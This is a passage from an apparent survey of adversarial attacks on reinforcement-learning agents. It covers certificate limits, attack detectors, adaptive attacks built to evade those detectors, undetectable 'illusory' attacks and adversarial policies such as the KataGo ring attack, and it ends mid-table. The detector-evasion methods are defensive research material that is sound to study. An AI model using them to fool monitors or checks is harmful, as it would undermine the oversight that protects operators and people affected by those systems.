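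The results for large budgets on the landing task are less informative than they seem. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the distance limit is already 0.68 at a budget of 0.1 and 0.95 at 0.2, and a limit of 1 would allow any change. Over most of the tested range, the bound should therefore be close to the noisy agent's worst possible return with no attacker present, which is what risk-averse training tries to raise.

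### What lies outside the permitted set

A return certificate with a proof like that of Kumar and colleagues holds even if the attacker knows the policy, the noise level and the proof, but only for the attacks that the proof covers. Kumar and colleagues assume that the attacker may know all the noise drawn so far but not the noise about to be added, so the certificate doesn't cover an attacker that can predict the agent's random numbers. They also assume that the attacker alters each frame only once, when it first arrives, which excludes attackers that change the agent's actions or tamper with its stored frames. The certified returns come from a simulator, and they apply to a real system only if the simulator matches it.

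Attack budgets that look alike can differ greatly in size. Zhang and colleagues let an attacker change every pixel of an Atari image by 1/255. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this change to an 84-by-84 image has a Euclidean length of $84/255 \approx 0.33$, and the combined change over 100 frames has a length of 3.3. Even with smoothing noise of $\sigma = 1$, a return that the agent reaches in 95% of unattacked episodes would then be guaranteed in only 5%. With $\sigma = 0.03$, changing a single frame this way reduces the guarantee to practically nothing. Smoothing certificates for these games therefore guarantee little or nothing against the attacks used in most studies of observation attacks.

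### Sets that fit the policy

Giving every component of an observation the same budget can also distort the result. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, added a constant error of 0.4 to one component at a time for an ordinary PPO agent on Hopper. The agent's return was 3,548 without an error, 3,584 with the error in the torso's angle, and 415 with the error in the torso's angular velocity.

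Chen and colleagues therefore start from a tolerated loss of discounted return and look for the largest permitted errors that should stay within it. The budget for component $i$ in state $s$ is

$$r_i(s) = \frac{\kappa - |g_i(s)|}{M_i(s)}$$

Here $g_i(s)$ estimates how strongly a small error in that component affects the return, $M_i(s)$ measures how quickly that effect grows as the error gets larger, and $\kappa$ rises with the tolerated loss. Budgets are smaller for sensitive components and in states where the robot is easily destabilised.

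The table shows the largest loss of discounted return on Hopper under four attacks. Without an attack, the agents' discounted returns were between 256 and 269.

| Training | Uniform budget 0.15 | Uniform budget 0.20 | Tolerated loss 20 | Tolerated loss 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 168.9 | 198.5 | 2.7 | 21.0 |
| SA regulariser | 0.6 | 28.4 | 14.6 | 30.8 |
| ATLA | 103.0 | 136.8 | 24.5 | 127.7 |
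| WocaR-RL | 25.7 | 151.7 | 9.3 | 21.7 |

The ranking depends on which budget is chosen, even when the budgets are uniform. WocaR-RL lost far less than ATLA at a budget of 0.15 but more at 0.20. With a tolerated loss of 40, ordinary PPO lost the least, but this doesn't make it the most robust, because each policy has its own set. The size of the set is a better guide to robustness, and the SA agent's budgets were larger than the other agents' for nearly every component.

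These losses were measured rather than certified. The formula relies on local approximations, and the loss stayed within the tolerance in 37 of 48 settings. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how far the loss can exceed the tolerance, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ that limit is nearly two million, even if no action's advantage exceeds 1 and the method uses its strongest penalty on changed actions.

Discounted return also understates damage that comes late in an episode. With a tolerated loss of 40, the PA-AD attack reduced the SA agent's discounted return on Hopper by only 12%, but cut the agent's total reward over the episode by 63%, from 3,203 to 1,198.

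## How does adversarial detection work, and can an attacker who knows the detector avoid it?

A certificate covers only the attacks allowed for in its proof, and adversarial training prepares an agent mainly for attacks like those it trained against. A detector might catch other attacks that the agent meets in use. The detector needs a baseline for what is normal, and researchers have tried predicted frames, expected rewards, typical sequences of actions and the shape of the policy's loss.

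### Visual foresight

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, built a detector for Atari games that checks each frame against a prediction. At each time step:

1. A second neural network predicts the current frame from the last few frames and actions.
2. The policy calculates its action probabilities for the predicted frame.
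3. The policy calculates them again for the frame that actually arrived.
4. The detector adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the car was 10 metres along a road at the previous step and moves 1 metre per step. Its predicted position is 11 metres, but the GPS reports 13. If the policy goes straight with probability 0.9 at 11 metres and 0.2 at 13 metres, and otherwise turns left, the total difference in action probabilities is $0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4$ out of a possible 2. Comparing actions makes more sense than comparing images, because a tiny adversarial change to an image has a large effect on the policy.

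Lin and colleagues trained the prediction network on a million unattacked frames per game. They then perturbed a random half of the frames with FGSM or one of two stronger gradient attacks, and counted a perturbation only if it changed the agent's action. In all five games, the detector compared well with three detectors taken from image classification, which examine one frame at a time. The paper reports these results as curves of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) against recall (the share of attacks that raise an alarm), not as a single detection rate. In Pong, detection improved as the prediction network became more accurate, so the method suits predictable settings, such as games and indoor robots, better than a busy street.

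When an attack lasts for several frames, the prediction network's input also contains perturbed frames. Lin and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because the attacker designed the perturbations to fool the policy, not the prediction network. The distance between the two sets of probabilities did track attacks that lasted 200 frames.

### AD3

In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and Marchal (2021) found that visual foresight can fail against a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern that the attacker adds to every frame. Their detector, AD3 (action distribution divergence detector), ignores the frames and measures how often one action follows another, because a trained agent's actions follow regular patterns. For example, a car that has just steered left might steer left again 70% of the time, and an attack that keeps changing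 its actions will shift that percentage.

AD3 first records 12 clean episodes and tabulates how often each action follows each other action. It then uses 24 more clean episodes to measure the KL divergence that a single episode's table normally has from this reference. During use, AD3 keeps a running table for the current episode and raises an alarm if the divergence exceeds its threshold by a set amount within a time window.

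Tekgul and Marchal tested five attacks on three agents in each of three games. In Pong, AD3 had perfect precision and recall in all 15 combinations. In Freeway it did so in 12, and its recall fell to 0.5 and 0.6 for two attacks on the PPO agent. Those attacks changed few of the agent's actions, which kept the table close to normal but also left the agent with a high return. AD3 did worse in Breakout, where its precision for the DQN agent was 0.7 against four attacks, and its precision and recall were both 0.2 against the fifth. Tekgul and Marchal ran only ten episodes per setting and chose AD3's parameters separately for each game and agent to get the best scores, so it could perform worse against an unfamiliar attack.

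AD3 makes more mistakes in Breakout because it has less time to collect actions. A table based on only a few actions is unreliable, so in Pong AD3 waits 400 steps before it checks for an attack, which is about 27 seconds of play if each step is one decision. An attacked agent can lose at Breakout in 112 steps, so AD3 has to check much sooner there. A car could crash well before AD3 had recorded enough actions for a reliable table.

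### Local curvature

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, devised a test that needs only the current observation. Let $a^*$ be the action the policy ranks highest at observation $s$, and let $J(s) = -\log \pi(a^* \mid s)$. The test takes a small step $\eta$ in a direction given by the signs of the gradient of $J$, holds $a^*$ fixed, and calculates

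$$\mathcal{L}(s) = J(s + \eta) - \bigl[J(s) + \nabla_s J(s) \cdot \eta\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the value $J$ would reach if it continued in a straight line. If $J(s)$ is 0.10 and the gradient gives a straight-line estimate of 0.15, but the true value is 0.12, then $\mathcal{L}$ is −0.03. A negative value means $J$ curves downwards, and a value near zero means it is almost straight.

On clean frames $\mathcal{L}$ was usually negative and varied little, while on attacked frames it was higher. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen explain the difference by how an attacker finds a perturbation. A gradient search stops where no small further step would help. They model the attacker as minimising a loss for its chosen action plus a penalty $D$ on distance from the true observation. If the curvature of $D$ is at most $c$, then at any local minimum the loss can't curve downwards by more than $c$ in any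 direction. The proof covers only attacked observations. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen found experimentally that the loss curves downwards more strongly at clean observations, which they attribute to training that adjusts the network's weights and not its inputs.

The defender sets the threshold by running the agent without an attack, recording the mean and standard deviation of $\mathcal{L}$, and choosing how many standard deviations from the mean should trigger an alarm. With false alarms on 1% of clean frames, the detector caught at least 99.4% of FGSM perturbations in each of seven Atari games. It caught between 71% and 99% of perturbations from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses many optimisation steps to find a small change that switches the action. Each test requires one gradient calculation and two runs of the policy network, which is fast enough for use at every step.

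### A supervisor that compares rewards

Havens, Jiang and Sarkar (2018), in *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries*, gave the agent two sub-policies, one for normal conditions and one for periods of attack. A supervisor decides which of them acts. Its only input is each sub-policy's recent advantage, which in its simplest form is

$$A_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

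The advantage measures how much better or worse a step turned out than expected. If a car in a state worth 60 loses a point and moves to a state worth 61.6, the advantage is about zero. If the next state is worth only 40, the advantage is −21.4, and a run of such large negative values suggests that something is wrong. Each sub-policy learns only from the steps on which it acts, so attacked readings should not spoil what the normal sub-policy has learned. *Learning to Cope with Adversarial Attacks* (2019) explains that the supervisor learns from the rewards alone and needs no labelled examples of attacks.

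In a pole-balancing test, attacks alternated with clean periods, lasting 5,000 and 10,000 steps. The supervisor started with two untrained sub-policies and learned to use one during attacks and the other between them, with few exceptions. Havens and colleagues do not report detection rates, and their attacks used random noise or a random bias rather than perturbations optimised against the agent.

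The method also detects an attack only after it has begun to harm the agent, as Havens and colleagues acknowledge. The delay could be long if rewards are uninformative. The car loses one point per step whether or not it is heading for the wall, and it estimates $V$ from readings that the attacker controls. A careful attacker could choose readings that make the car appear safe until it crashes.

### False alarms over an episode

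A detector that seems accurate at each step can still be unusable over a whole episode. If it raises a false alarm with probability 0.001 per step, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a clean episode of 1,000 steps is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

| False alarms per step | Average number in 1,000 clean steps | Clean episodes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | almost 100% |
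| 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 1% |

The curvature test's figures are for the false-alarm rate in the top row. To disturb only one clean episode in a hundred, the test would need a rate a thousand times lower, and it would then miss more attacks. Real errors probably aren't independent. If false alarms cluster in unusual stretches of play, they affect fewer episodes but occur several times in each.

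A detector can instead add up evidence over time. The CUSUM rule keeps a running total of how far each step's anomaly score exceeds its usual level, never lets the total drop below zero, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. One odd reading is then not enough to trigger the alarm, but detection takes longer, and an attacker can exploit the delay if a few wrong actions are enough to do the damage.

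The problem is worse when attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches every attacked episode and raises a false alarm in 3% of clean ones. If one episode in 1,000 is under attack, there will be about 30 false alarms for every real one, and an operator would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

### What the agent does after an alarm

An image classifier can leave a suspicious picture unlabelled, but for a car moving at speed, doing nothing is also an action. A detector therefore protects the car only if there is something sensible to do after an input is flagged.

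When visual foresight raises an alarm, the policy can act on the predicted frame instead of the observed one. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, agents that did this maintained their scores even when a large share of frames were attacked, whereas choosing random actions after each alarm did not work. This response depends on an accurate prediction, but the prediction is made from recent frames, which the attacker may also have altered.

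Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, try to recover the true observation using two networks that compress and then reconstruct a sequence of observations. The first, trained on clean sequences, flags an attack if any component of the latest observation differs too much from its reconstruction. The second, the denoiser, then estimates what the observation was before the attack. To train the denoiser, Xiong and colleagues recorded clean observations and applied two gradient-based attacks to the recordings, which gave them examples without making a robot fall.

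The tests used five simulated robots, each controlled by a PPO agent and by an agent trained with TD3, another standard algorithm. Under an SA-RL attack, the defence raised the Hopper PPO agent's return from 247 to 3,068, close to its return of 3,201 without an attack. The defence did less well on Ant, where the PPO agent's return was 5,538 without an attack but only 1,042 under a critic-based attack. The detectors missed fewer than 4% of attacked observations in nearly all settings, so detection wasn't the main weakness. Even when an attack is detected, the denoised observation may not be good enough to act on.

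Their worst detector flagged 5% of clean observations as adversarial, or about 50 false alarms in 1,000 steps. Yet the agents kept 91% to 100% of their clean returns, because a false alarm only replaces a good reading with a slightly worse estimate. The same error rate would be intolerable if each alarm stopped the robot, so the acceptable rate depends on what the system does after an alarm.

Havens and colleagues have the agent fall back to another policy when an attack is detected. To test this separately from detection, they told the supervisor exactly when attacks were happening. Under intermittent attacks averaging 200 steps, the two sub-policies together earned 0.55 of the full return during training, compared with 0.24 for a single policy. In tests without attacks, they earned 0.99, compared with 0.47. This is evidence that attacked data can harm a policy that keeps learning, and that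 separating the data helps. But the second sub-policy isn't safe by design. It only learns what works under the attacks it meets, and it has to take over from whatever state the agent is in when an attack is detected.

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop the agent. Tekgul and Marchal suspended a Pong game whenever AD3 raised an alarm. Without a defence, the agent lost all ten games under every attack. With AD3 it lost none, because a suspended game counted as neither a loss nor a win. However, a robot that stops whenever it is attacked still fails at its task, and an attacker who only wants to halt a delivery vehicle could set off the alarm on purpose. Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, cannot stop safely.

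### Attackers that know the detector

Lin and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the policy's parameters but not that a detector is present. Their results therefore apply to static attackers, and in 2017 they called defence against adaptive ones an open problem. They expected an adaptive attacker to start earlier, to corrupt the frames used for prediction, or to search for frames that make the predicted frame itself adversarial. Starting earlier would expose the attacker for longer. They knew of no prediction network that could be manipulated into producing adversarial frames, but they didn't test either attack.

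According to Tekgul and Marchal, an attacker can evade AD3 by perturbing fewer frames, or by perturbing a few chosen frames to steer the agent into a particular state. They point out that attacking less often also does less harm. That holds in Pong, where missing one ball loses one point, but not in a task where a single wrong turn ends the episode. In such a task, AD3 would have only one unusual action to count.

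Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen made a more serious attempt to evade their own curvature test. They first tried feature matching, in which the attacker makes the network's outputs on an attacked frame resemble those on a clean frame where the agent prefers a different action. This reduced the detection rate of an older method, based on how a classifier's outputs change under noise, to below 2%, but the curvature test still caught between 86% and 99% of perturbations.

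They then added the detector's own statistic to the Carlini–Wagner attack:

$$\min_{\hat{s}} \; c \cdot J(\hat{s}) + \|\hat{s} - s\|^2 + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}(\hat{s})$$

Here $J$ is the attacker's loss for switching the action. The last term favours false observations with a low $\mathcal{L}$, which clean observations also have. Because $\mathcal{L}$ involves the sign of a gradient, which has no useful derivative, they used a smooth approximation when calculating the attack's gradients. They ran up to 30,000 iterations per attack and searched over all the attack's settings. The table shows the share of perturbations detected, again with false alarms on 1% of clean frames.

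| Game | Attack that ignores the detector | Attack aimed at the detector |
|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 99% | 85% |
| Alien | 95% | 45% |
| Riverraid | 91% | 65% |
| Boxing | 86% | 71% |
| Pong | 85% | 71% |
| Seaquest | 72% | 38% |
| Robotank | 71% | 66% |

The average falls from 86% to 63%. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen conclude that the detector remains effective, which is reasonable if the attacker needs to perturb many frames. Even in Seaquest, if detections are independent, the chance of perturbing ten frames without an alarm is $0.62^{10}$, or less than 1%. An attacker that needs to perturb only one or two frames is much more likely to avoid detection.

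The table may also understate what an attacker can achieve. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen found that perturbations which were harder to detect were also less likely to change the agent's action, and they considered only settings that reduced the attack's impact by at most 10%. An attacker willing to accept a larger reduction could presumably lower the detection rate further. Their attack also treats each frame separately. A learned attacker could choose the moments when an undetected perturbation does most harm.

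Xiong and colleagues attacked the policy and the denoiser as a single network, while also trying to keep the detector's reconstruction error low. Compared with attacks that ignored the defence, these adaptive attacks lowered the agent's return by at most 28%, from 3,516 to about 2,530 for the TD3 agent on Ant under one gradient attack. This is a weak test of the defence, because the adaptive attack left the agent with a higher return in 23 of the 40 combinations of agent and attack. One agent's return on Hopper was 63% higher. The adaptive attacks were therefore far from the best possible, since an attacker who knows about a defence can always ignore it and do at least as well as an attack that isn't adaptive.

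Xiong and colleagues suggest that the attacks were hard to optimise because both networks sample randomly and because the attacks had to fool the detector and the policy at once. A known way to overcome such randomness is to average the attack's loss over many random draws. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen did this with 50 draws when they attacked a simpler detector that adds random noise, and detection fell in every game. The 28% also compares two attacked returns. Relative to clean performance, the worst result was the Ant PPO agent's return of 1,042, a loss of 81%, under an attack not adapted to the defence.

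### Is detection easier than resistance?

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that, for classifiers, detecting adversarial inputs is only slightly easier than labelling them correctly, even though a detector only has to recognise that something is wrong. His theorem concerns a classifier that may reject an input. Such a classifier is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ around a clean input if it labels that input correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered input within $\varepsilon$. From any classifier that is robust in this sense, one can build another that never rejects and is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$.

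The construction is easiest to follow for a single decision by the car. Suppose its detector is robust to GPS errors of up to 2 metres, and an attacker shifts the reading by at most 1 metre:

1. If the detector accepts the reading, the car takes the action for that reading. The guarantee ensures that it is correct.
2. If the detector rejects the reading, the car searches every position within 1 metre of it for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the true position is that close and the detector accepts clean readings.
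3. The car takes the action for the position it finds. This position is within 1 metre of the reading, which is within 1 metre of the truth, so it lies within 2 metres of the true position. The detector accepts it, so by the guarantee its action is correct.

The car now acts correctly under any error of up to 1 metre and never has to reject a reading. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, since a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ yields a detector robust at $\varepsilon$, though the detector may reject more clean inputs.

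Neither construction is practical, because searching every nearby input of a neural network usually takes far too long. Tramèr instead uses the theorem to check whether detectors' claimed results are plausible. One detector for small photographs had a claimed accuracy of 75% against changes of up to 2.9 in Euclidean length, counting rejections of attacked images as correct. By the theorem, that implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a classifier well beyond the best then known. Their designers had mostly tested them on fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke many of them. A slow classifier this robust is possible, but Tramèr argues that it would be surprising, since robust classifiers seem to lack training data more than computing power. Certified defences, whose figures are proven, fit the theorem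 closely. A detector certified at a budget of 8/255 had 37% accuracy, and a classifier certified at half that budget had 39%.

The theorem covers single classifications. It also applies to one step of an agent's task if each state has one correct action and the detector examines only the current observation. Near-perfect detection at every step, against every attack within a budget, would then imply that some policy can resist attacks half that size, and a claim of such detection deserves the same scepticism. The published detection rates for agents are for particular attacks, so they do not have this implication.

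The theorem doesn't cover several features of sequential tasks. Often more than one action is good enough, and the return matters more than any single choice. Detectors such as visual foresight and AD3 also use the history of the episode, which limits what an attacker can plausibly report. A policy with memory could use that history too, so having it doesn't obviously favour detection over resistance. Most importantly, Tramèr counts every rejection of an attacked input as a success. For an agent that can't abstain, a rejection helps only if the agent then responds well, so the car could still crash even with a detector that is robust in Tramèr's sense.

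### Illusory attacks

The detectors described so far look for side effects of an attack, such as an implausible frame or an unusual action. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, asked how much harm an attacker can do while leaving almost no side effects. Let $\rho$ be the probability distribution over whole sequences of observations and actions when nobody attacks the agent, and $\rho_\nu$ the distribution under attacker $\nu$. An illusory attack solves

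$$\min_\nu \; \mathbb{E}_\nu[G] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_\nu) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \rho}\left[\log \frac{\rho(\tau)}{\rho_\nu(\tau)}\right] \le d$$

where $G$ is the agent's return, $\tau$ is one sequence and $d$ is the permitted detectability. The constraint limits every detector that relies on observations and actions. If a detector raises false alarms in a share $\alpha$ of clean episodes and catches a share $q$ of attacked ones, then

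$$\alpha \log\frac{\alpha}{q} + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-q} \le d$$

With a permitted divergence of $d = 0.1$ per episode and false alarms in 3% of clean episodes, no detector can catch more than about 17% of attacked episodes. If the attack continues for ten independent episodes, the permitted divergence adds up to 1, and a detector that judges all ten together could catch up to 69% of attacks at the same false-alarm rate.

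If $d = 0$, the two distributions are identical and evidence never accumulates. Franzmeyer and colleagues call this a perfect illusory attack. Their smallest example is a one-step task that starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3. The attacker always reports state 1 as state 2, and reports state 2 as state 1 half the time. The agent still observes state 1 a third of the time, as it would without an attack, but two thirds of the reports are false. Its expected return falls from 1 to 1/6. An attacker that lied every time would reduce the return to 0, but the agent would then observe state 1 too often.

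A perfect attack is possible only if the task has some randomness. If a task always starts in the same state and every action has a predictable result, the agent's actions determine what it should observe, so the attacker would have to report the true observations. A random starting state can be enough. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the pole is equally likely to start leaning left or right. The attacker reports the mirror image of the true starting state, then uses the correct physics to calculate each false observation from the previous one and the agent's action. The agent sees a pole that behaves normally and that it is balancing well, while the real pole, leaning the other way, falls.

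None of the earlier detectors could catch such an attack from observations and actions alone. Each false frame follows correctly from the last, so it would agree with visual foresight's prediction. The agent's actions keep their usual frequencies, so AD3 would not flag them. The observations match those that occur naturally, so the curvature test would give normal values.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained attackers to satisfy the constraint approximately, using a penalty whose weight adjusts automatically during training, as in RaC. They estimated detectability from the squared distance between each false observation and the one that would physically follow from the previous false observation. The agent used Haider and colleagues' 2023 detector, with a CUSUM rule set to raise false alarms in about 3% of clean episodes. Each cell below gives the agent's return, then the share of episodes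 in which the detector raised an alarm.

| Task | No attack | SA-RL | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 / 3% | −1,387 / 100% | −980 / 4% | −1,205 / 3% |
| CartPole | 500 / 3% | 9 / 100% | 11 / 4% | 30 / 3% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 / 3% | −1,644 / 100% | −241 / 0% | 6 / 3% |
| Hopper | 958 / 3% | −762 / 96% | −261 / 2% | 679 / 3% |

SA-RL did more damage but set off the alarm almost every time. The learned illusory attacks also ruined the agents' performance, but raised the alarm rate by no more than a percentage point over clean episodes. The effect of perfect attacks varied more, and on Hopper the agent kept 71% of its return. Each attack's budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change at each step, on a scale where the largest observation is 1. The budget was 0.2, which Franzmeyer and colleagues call large, for SA-RL and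 the learned attacks, and 1 for the perfect attacks. With a budget of 0.05, the learned attack still cut the HalfCheetah agent's return to −181 and set off no alarms.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tuned the learned attacks to this detector's sensitivity in each task, so a better detector might catch them. Even a better detector would not catch the perfect attacks unless it had another source of information.

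The study also tested ten university students, who watched an introductory video of Pendulum and CartPole and then judged whether each of a series of short clips showed the same system. They marked 81% of clips under SA-RL as suspicious, but only 32% of clips under the illusory attack, compared with 34% of clean clips. With ten participants, the study could have missed a modest difference. The clips were also short (ten frames for CartPole), and a trained operator watching for longer might do better.

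### Trusted observation channels

Analysing the falsified data cannot reveal a perfect illusory attack, so Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend protecting the hardware and the system as well as the software, including hardening observation channels against tampering. They propose this as future work and did not test it.

To stay hidden, an attacker must keep all the agent's inputs consistent with one another, including any it can't alter. Suppose a car has a wheel sensor wired directly to its controller, so the attacker can't change its readings. A false GPS track must then match the distance the wheels actually travel, which rules out most attacks. The attacker could still use a track that starts in the wrong place and moves correctly from there. To catch that, the car needs a trusted input that reveals its absolute position, such as a protected camera that recognises landmarks.

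Rewards can also serve as a trusted channel. Havens and colleagues assume that the attacker can't change them, so their supervisor has something reliable to compare. Franzmeyer and colleagues instead assume that a deployed agent can judge its success only from observations the attacker may have falsified. Which assumption holds depends on the system. A warehouse can count delivered parcels independently of its robots' sensors, but the count arrives late and shows only that something went wrong, not which reading was false.

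## What happens when the attacker is another player that has learned to win?

Trusted sensors don't help when every reading is true and the danger comes from another player's actions. A second driver could obey every traffic rule and still move in ways that make the car brake or swerve at the wrong moment. This attacker follows an adversarial policy. It doesn't tamper with the agent's observations, so the attack budget $\varepsilon$ doesn't apply, and only the rules of the game and the physics of the environment limit what it can do.

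### Adversarial policies in robot games

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained such opponents for four games between simulated robots. The victims were published agents that had learned by self-play (practising against copies or earlier versions of the players in training). Each victim had practised for at least 680 million time steps.

The victim's policy stayed fixed, so the attacker faced an ordinary MDP, as in SA-RL. But the attacker's actions were legal moves in the game, whereas in SA-RL they are false observations. The attacker trained with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training, and received a reward only at the end of each game. It needed no access to the victim's network.

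In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of games. The adversarial blocker won 86% without standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. A blocker that moved at random and one that didn't move at all each won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the adversary's wins.

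Gleave and colleagues then hid the opponent from the runner, by replacing its observations of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical starting position.

| Runner | Wins against normal blocker | Wins against adversarial blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Observes the blocker | 53% | 14% |
| Blocker hidden | 22% | 99% |

Hiding a normal blocker from the runner puts the runner at a disadvantage, as expected, but hiding the adversarial blocker makes the runner almost unbeatable. The attack must therefore work through what the runner observes, not through physical interference.

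The attack was weaker in the other games. In humanoid sumo, the player that falls first loses, so the adversary couldn't lie down. It learned to kneel in the centre of the ring, which worked very well against one victim but less well than a normal opponent against two others. The adversary did poorly in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that it could influence less of what the victim observes, since the victim observes 15 components of a four-legged opponent's position and 24 of a humanoid's. But a four-legged robot is also steadier, and comparing two bodies can't separate these explanations.

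Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner retrained only against the adversary forgot how to play against a normal blocker. One retrained against both did better, though the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first adversary had. The new adversaries had to trip the runner to win, which suggests that retraining had removed the original weakness but left another.

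### Best response and exploitability

Rock-paper-scissors shows why retraining against one opponent may not help. A best response to a policy is the opposing policy that scores highest against it, so the best response to an agent that always plays rock is to always play paper. If the agent retrains against paper, it learns to play scissors, and a new attacker beats it with rock.

The exploitability of a policy $\pi$ measures how much a best response gains:

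$$E(\pi) = \max_{\nu} u(\nu, \pi) - v$$

Here $u(\nu, \pi)$ is the attacker's expected score with policy $\nu$, and $v$ is what the attacker would score if both sides played perfectly. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, $v = 0$. Suppose the agent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $p_R$, $p_P$ and $p_S$. The attacker's expected scores are

$$u(\text{rock}) = p_S - p_P, \qquad u(\text{paper}) = p_R - p_S, \qquad u(\text{scissors}) = p_P - p_R$$

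The attacker's expected payoffs from rock, paper and scissors always add up to zero, so at least one is positive unless all three are zero. They are all zero only when the agent plays each move a third of the time, so that is the only policy nobody can exploit. An agent that plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each has an exploitability of 0.25, because an attacker who always plays paper gains an average of 0.25 per game.

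No one can compute the best response in a large game, but a trained adversary gives a lower bound on exploitability.

Self-play can fall into the same cycle as retraining. Practising against many older versions reduces the cycling, and idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a policy that nobody can exploit. However, real training covers only a tiny part of a large game. Both players also learn from the same games, so they can miss the same weaknesses. If neither has learned to punish a mistake, making it doesn't reduce a player's reward, so training doesn't correct it.

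Go is a good test of whether this matters for very strong agents. Both players see the whole board, so perfect play doesn't require random choices, unlike in rock-paper-scissors. But there are about $10^{172}$ possible positions, and self-play reaches very few of them.

### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it, learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses these outputs to look ahead. The number of "visits" per move measures how much it searches.

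Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its parameters. Its tree search used that network to predict the victim's replies, whereas an ordinary search assumes that both players choose moves the same way. An untrained attacker would lose every game, so it first played early, weak versions of KataGo that didn't use search, then moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

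The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

Repeating the attack against the patched program produced a different strategy. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues estimate that training this attacker took roughly 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched program playing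 without search. It also won 97% of games against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans.

KataGo's results against the attacker improved only slowly as it searched more. When KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

Wang and colleagues also found that amateurs can beat the attacker, even though the attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that such cycles should become rare as players get stronger. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Players have since used the strategy against several other programs, so the weakness isn't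 specific to KataGo.

KataGo's developer gave a likely explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later research by the non-profit FAR.AI. Rings of this kind are rare in self-play, so the network gets too few examples to learn how to judge them. They also come in a vast number of variants, depending on the size of the ring, the state of the group inside it and how many empty points each group has left. A defender has to learn all of these variants, or a general rule that covers them, because an adversary needs to find only one that works.

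### Three defences for Go programs

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to close this gap.

Since December 2022, KataGo's developer has started a share of self-play games, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent, from hand-built positions in which the attack is already under way. This reduced the original attacker's win rate to zero. But Wang and colleagues fine-tuned that attacker to win 47% of games against a network from May 2023. Tseng and colleagues attacked later networks, from December 2023 and May 2024.

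**Iterated adversarial training.** In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained the victim until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new victim. The victim played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself, so that it wouldn't forget normal play. With enough search, the victim lost only a few percent of games to attackers from earlier rounds. They also trained two new attackers, not used in any round, to test it.

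KataGo and the other vulnerable programs use convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small local patches. One theory was that such networks can't trace a whole ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. With heavy search, it played at roughly the level of top human players.

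| Victim | Attacker | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute, as share of victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
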